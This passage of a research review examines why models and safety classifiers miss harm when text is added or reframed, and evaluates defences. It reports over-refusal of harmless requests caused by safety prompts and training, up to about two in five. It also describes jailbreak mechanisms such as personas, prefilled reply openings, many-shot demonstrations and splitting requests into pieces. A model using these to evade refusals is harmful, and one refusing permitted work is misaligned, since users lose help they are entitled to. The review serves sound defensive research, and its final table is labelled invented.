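| Copies of the unsafe passage only | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Chen, Wu and Hu examined attention in six classifiers and found that the share on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. Since the input had become 128 times longer, this suggests that the classifiers could still pick out the passage to some extent. When the added text was copies of the passage, the share rose, as expected, because there was little other text to attend to. The control with copies shows that length alone accounts for only a modest part of the missed passages.

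Across lengths and classifiers, lower attention was associated with weaker unsafe scores and more missed passages, even after controlling for length. These are correlations, but Chen, Wu and Hu also ran two interventions on the same six classifiers. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when they hid everything except the unsafe passage. It fell to 24.0% when they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the input was not enough to improve detection.

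The other intervention multiplied the attention that selected heads paid to the unsafe passage by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads had almost no effect. Lost attention in these heads is therefore a cause of the failures, but probably a small one, because hiding the filler helped more than three times as much.

Dilution may explain why a classifier misses a harmful passage without explaining why a chat model answers a harmful request, because the chat model has to refuse as well as detect harm. GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks when Hadeliya and colleagues added random text. If dilution were the main influence on refusals, long filler should consistently weaken them.

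### Heads that attack text suppresses

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), a study of individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, suggests that added text can do more than compete for attention. The study used pairs of prompts in which the model refused a direct request but answered a jailbreak version of it. It scored each head by how much the head's output contributed to the refusal direction.

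On Llama-3-8B, 21 of the 416 heads analysed, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed strongly for direct requests but much less for jailbreaks. Another 17, mainly in the middle layers, contributed even more for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and 80 responded to harm about equally in both. The numbers for Llama-2-7B were similar, except that only 43 heads responded about equally in both. This classification is correlational, but it shows that part of the network can still signal harm when the model complies.

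Yin and colleagues then traced each head's score back to the tokens in the prompt. The words of the harmful request affected the suppressed and strengthened heads in much the same way. The difference came from the text added by the jailbreak, which lowered the suppressed heads' scores and raised the strengthened heads' scores. These opposite effects are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the heads, but it is still informative that they came from the added text. Competition for attention could weaken both groups, but it can't by itself explain why one group became stronger.

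Yin and colleagues gave the models direct harmful requests and pushed the output of the suppressed heads away from refusal. Changing only eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3-8B and 81.6% on Llama-2-7B. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is enough to break refusals in these models, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show jailbreaks succeed for the same reason. A closer test would be to restore these heads during a real jailbreak and check whether the model refuses.

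The signals that persist during jailbreaks are also weaker. Average activity along the refusal direction in the middle and later layers was about 28% lower for jailbreaks than for direct requests on Llama-3-8B, and 44% lower on Llama-2-7B. Switching off the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by only 14% and 18%, respectively, so these heads can't be its only source.

### Failing to notice harm or failing to act on it

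A model that answers a harmful request may have no clear signal that the request is harmful, or it may have the signal and still not refuse. Both seem to happen, depending on how the prompt has changed. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns on Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt, before the reply began:

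| Change to the request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request to sound different | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The model seems to have noticed that it should refuse the persona prompts but failed to act on this, whereas it seems not to have noticed with the disguised prompts. The rewritten requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them even though its refusal signal was present. A refusal signal in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

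Chua and colleagues also report that harm signals return while the model is writing its answer, even when they were absent from the prompt. The signals were strong for the persona and rewriting jailbreaks and moderate for the code jailbreak. They conclude that the model "knows what it is producing". But they found the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so any harmful answer should score fairly high on it. They also took each measurement at the token where the signal peaked. These measurements are all correlational, and this result shows only that the model represents the harmful content of its answer, not that it judges the answer wrong.

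The clearest cases of a model failing to act on a harm signal occur when researchers supply the opening words of its reply. The prompt stays the same, and causal attention prevents the added words from changing the model's representation of it. In Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a supplied opening cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%, while the harm signal in the prompt's representation was still strong. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 prompts and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with stronger harm signals.

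When Kwon then added the harm direction to the model's activity during the reply, the model refused 48% of the prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of the same strength. Completely replacing the activity brought back every refusal, but so did replacing it with activity from harmless prompts, which suggests that any large enough disturbance would interrupt the answer. Compared with random directions, the harm direction had a real but partial effect, concentrated in the first half of the short replies Kwon studied.

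Another intervention suggests that harmful replies can come from a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. In a base model with no safety training, this cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. The base model had no safety mechanism, so the opening doesn't need to overcome one to have this effect. In a chat model, the same tendency can outweigh a harm signal that is still present.

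Klerings and colleagues likewise found no loss of the harm signal under grammatical changes, although their probe was only moderately accurate. Roleplay may work similarly. *SpecCloak* (2026), a study of requests for harmful code, cites work in which roleplay framing weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Prompts that weaken refusal by the same amount can still differ in how often they lead to harmful help. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compared components of roleplay prompts. Two combinations had almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but the models gave harmful help in 50.5% of cases with one and 65.8% with the other.

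## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

A model that ignored context would be immune to framing, but it would also be much less useful. Suppose someone asks for help getting into a locked car. The model should help if they have explained that their own keys are inside, and decline if they have said that the car belongs to a neighbour who told them to keep away from it. A good defence lets the model use these explanations but stops a pasted article about the history of the car industry from changing its answer.

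The model can't check who owns the car. Developers therefore also have to decide how much potential harm an unverified explanation can excuse.

### How OpenAI states the aim

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026, argues that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

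According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people want. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance as adjusting to context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

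OpenAI rejects both following instructions only literally, which fails in situations nobody anticipated, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. The Spec also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless an instruction explicitly says otherwise, so calling a task a simulation should not by itself make a model careless about them.

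These principles still leave difficult cases to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a passage quoted in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Only experiments can show how closely the models follow the document.

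### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A defence that looks for a harmful request will find nothing if no single passage contains one. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, which they either included whole or split into incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. They report a safety ratio, which is the share of replies that a judge model scored below 5 out of 5 for fulfilling the harmful request:

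| Text around the request | Whole request in one place | Request split into pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Most of the gap appeared even without any surrounding text, so length mattered less than the need to infer the request's aim. The models also differed widely. At 64,000 tokens, the average safety ratio for split requests was 78% on GPT-5.2 and 6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

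The safety ratio differs from a refusal rate because a reply with some harmful content can score 4 and count as safe, and so can a reply from a model that never worked out what the pieces meant. To check whether models could combine the pieces, Fu and colleagues made harmless versions of the requests and split them in the same way. GPT-oss-20b identified 95% to 100% of the harmless aims, but its safety ratio on the harmful ones fell as low as 40%. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash were also highly accurate on the harmless versions. These models could evidently combine the pieces but often failed to refuse the harmful requests.

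Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, because the whole requests kept their original wording while a model wrote the pieces. Klerings and colleagues found that rewording alone can weaken refusals.

Moving the pieces towards the beginning, middle or end of the text made little difference on GPT-oss-120b, so this experiment shows no recency bias. The distance between the pieces mattered more. That model's safety ratio averaged 86.1% when they were next to each other and 68.0% when they were spread throughout the text. On GPT-oss-20b, the averages were almost equal (73.8% and 72.3%).

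### Safety instructions and longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues then added a system prompt telling the models to consider whether the combined information could cause harm before replying. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless but sensitive queries, each at three context lengths, and counted only complete refusals.

| Model | Safety ratio without the prompt | Safety ratio with it | Over-refusal without the prompt | Over-refusal with it |
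|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The gains are large, as they were when Chu and colleagues told models to check a text for harm before translating it. The experiment had no neutral system prompt for comparison, so part of the improvement might come from adding any instruction at all. But neutral instructions weakened refusals in other work, so they are unlikely to produce gains this large.

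As a side effect, the prompt led to 21 extra refusals in 300 replies on GPT-oss-20b and 33 on GPT-5.2. On GPT-4.1, refusals of harmless queries fell from 10 to 5, which is too small a change to show that the prompt made the model more willing to answer.

Whether the system prompt is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose GPT-5.2 receives 10,000 sensitive-looking requests, of which 100 are harmful and split into pieces. If the measured rates apply, the system prompt would prevent about 21 fully harmful answers and add about 1,090 refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 50 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer could reduce unnecessary refusals by using the prompt only where harmful requests are more common.

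More reasoning also helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio on split requests rose from 12% at the low reasoning setting to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's failures at 16,000 tokens by reading its written reasoning. At the low setting, the model failed to identify the harm in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied. At the high setting, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. This suggests longer reasoning mainly helped the model notice harm, although written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes.

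On GPT-oss-20b, the high reasoning setting used about 12 times as much reasoning text as the low one, which makes replies slower and more expensive. Longer reasoning also doesn't always help. In the jailbreak that made models work on a harmless puzzle first, s1-32B complied more often as its reasoning got longer. The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length.

### Sharpening attention

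Other defences change the model's computation at inference, meaning while it processes a prompt, without retraining it. Hu and colleagues propose Attention Sharpening, which concentrates each attention head on the tokens that already receive the most attention. If a token has an attention score s, its share of the attention on the prompt becomes:

shareᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Setting the temperature, T, to 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and lower values make them more unequal. The method keeps the total attention on the prompt constant and changes only how the head divides it.

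At T = 0.5, the formula squares each token's weight before computing its share of attention. Suppose a harmful word has a weight of 10 and 20 other tokens have a weight of 1 each. The harmful word's share rises from 10/30, or 33%, to 100/120, or 83%. But if the only other token has a weight of 20, the harmful word's share falls from 10/30 to 100/500, or 20%. Sharpening can therefore restore attention to a harmful word that many weak tokens have diluted, but it can reduce that attention further if another token has a larger weight.

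Hu and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against four small models and reran them with sharpening. They measured ordinary performance by win rate, the share of 805 everyday instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success rate with sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
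| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

With sharpening, the attack success rate averaged 51% and the win rate fell by an average of 2.4 points. The attack success rate without sharpening was 100% because the collection contained only prompts that had already worked. Replies vary between runs, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second run even without a defence.

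A separate test avoided this problem by running a new automated attack against models that already had the defence. The average attack success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. The weaker models benefited most. At the lowest temperature, the rate fell from 63% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% for Llama3.1-8B.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that lower temperatures reduce the quality of ordinary replies. They did not measure over-refusal separately. A win rate on everyday instructions could easily miss it, because few of those instructions sound dangerous.

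Sharpening is also not clearly better than the alternatives. Token Highlighter, which weakens the influence of selected words in the prompt, had a slightly lower average attack success rate (48%) and a higher win rate (82.9%, compared with 80.7% for sharpening). But it needs an extra calculation and about twice the memory, while sharpening adds almost no computation or memory use. SmoothLLM, which combines the replies to 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut the attack success rate to 29%, but its win rate was only 66.1%.

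### Checking long text in pieces

Developers can also leave the chat model unchanged and improve the classifier that screens its prompts and replies. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu tested two ways to help classifiers find unsafe passages in long texts. One splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately, and flags the whole text if any looks unsafe. The other sharpens attention only in heads that consistently focus on unsafe passages. Both run only when the classifier has labelled the full text safe, so they can't overturn a correct warning.

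The table gives averages for six classifiers. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Test | Original classifiers | Checking in pieces | Sharpening selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages placed in encyclopedia text (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks (share caught) | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Requests in long harmless passages (share caught) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
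| First set of long replies (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Second set of long replies (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

The researchers chose the settings using part of the encyclopedia data and kept them fixed for the other four tests, so the improvement on those tests is evidence that the methods work beyond the texts used to tune them. When the surrounding text was conversation, computer code or Chinese, checking in pieces also raised F1 by 12.1 to 24.0 points, and sharpening raised it by 8.6 to 12.0.

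The 100% score for many-shot jailbreaks is less impressive than it looks. More than half of the average gain came from one classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, whose score rose from 10.6% to 100%. Its initial score was low mostly because it followed the demonstrations in the text and produced output that the researchers' software could not read as a label, not because it classified the attacks as safe. The test also contained only attacks, so it could not measure false alarms.

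False alarms are the main risk of checking many pieces. A text of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If each harmless piece had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 47% (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). The rise in F1 shows that better detection outweighed any extra false alarms on these tests, but false alarms could matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe texts are much rarer. Checking in pieces slightly lowered F1 on both sets of long replies for PolyGuard, a classifier that was already fairly robust.

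Separate pieces also lack the context that can show a passage's purpose. A classifier may treat a racist slogan the same way whether it comes from a propaganda leaflet or a museum's history lesson. Checking in pieces could also miss the split requests that Fu and colleagues studied, because no piece contains the whole aim. Sharpening selected heads keeps the full text together, which may explain why some developers would accept its smaller gain. It also needs much less extra processing.

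### What training can teach

Training can make refusals more robust, but the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions given extra safety training. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Version | Safety ratio, whole requests | Safety ratio, split requests | Over-refusal |
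|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both training methods existed before this test, so the split requests show how well their effects carry over to an unfamiliar framing. SafePATH did much better than STAR-1 with a similar over-refusal rate, so general caution can't explain all of its advantage. But models trained with either method refused about two in five harmless requests, so they have not learned to separate real changes in purpose from superficial ones.

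Kim and Kim achieved a better balance by training on reasons without stock refusals, which greatly reduced over-refusal and raised harmful compliance only slightly. A reason may help more than a stock phrase because it explains what is wrong with the request, which can stay the same when the framing changes. Testing this would require framings absent from the training examples.

Other training experiments show why such tests are needed. Finetuning on refusals in mixed grammatical forms greatly reduced the attack success rate for conditionals but raised it for commands. Finetuning on unfinished sentences mostly didn't help with other types of continuation. Preference optimisation, or the data used for it, may help more broadly, since the amplification from harmless demonstrations in OLMo disappeared after that stage.

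Paired training examples could target the distinction more directly. Suppose the same tenant's letter of complaint appears in two examples. In one, the user asks for a summary, and the model provides it. In the other, the user asks for a version that falsely appears to come from a different tenant, and the model declines. Because the letter is identical in both, the model can't use its topic or wording to decide which request to refuse, and has to rely on what the user asks it to do with the letter.

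Another option is to train a model to identify the requested operation, such as translating or extending a text, before it decides how to respond. The model can't decide from the operation alone, because even a faithful translation can spread dangerous material. Researchers would also need to leave some operations out of the training data and test the model on them, to check that it had learned more than a list of familiar tasks.

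### How to test a defence

A fair test runs the same final request alone, with related text, and with matched unrelated text, placing the added text before the request in some prompts and after it in others. The added text could be modeled on the method of Chen, Wu and Hu, who put each passage at the same position in texts of equal length, filled once with random encyclopedia extracts and once with the extracts most similar to the passage.

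If the prompt contains demonstrations, researchers should also shuffle them several times. Otherwise, a defence might seem to work only because harmless demonstrations happened to come last.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin with similar wording and structure. With 100 such pairs, five arrangements of text, the defence on or off, and five attempts each, the experiment would produce 10,000 replies per model. Invented results for three of the arrangements show why the twins matter:

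| Added text | Harmful requests answered, without → with defence | Harmless twins answered, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 5% → 2% | 96% → 94% |
| Unrelated | 20% → 10% | 95% → 90% |
| Related | 35% → 12% | 95% → 70% |

Without the defence, related text raises harmful compliance by 15 points more than unrelated text does. With the defence, the difference is only 2 points, so the defence seems to remove nearly all of the effect of relevance. However, the defence also makes the model refuse many of the requests' harmless twins when the surrounding text is on the same topic, probably because the model now treats the topic itself as a sign of harm.

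The test should also include prompts in which context does change the purpose, such as the two explanations for the locked car. A defence that gave the same answer to both would score well on consistency but fail at the original aim. The scoring should also separate refusals from harmless general explanations, because they have different drawbacks for the user.

Researchers should choose the defence's settings on separate data, then test it against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They should also test several model families and report each separately. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the same system prompt raised over-refusal by 11 points on GPT-5.2 but not on GPT-4.1, and averaging the two would have hidden most of the increase.
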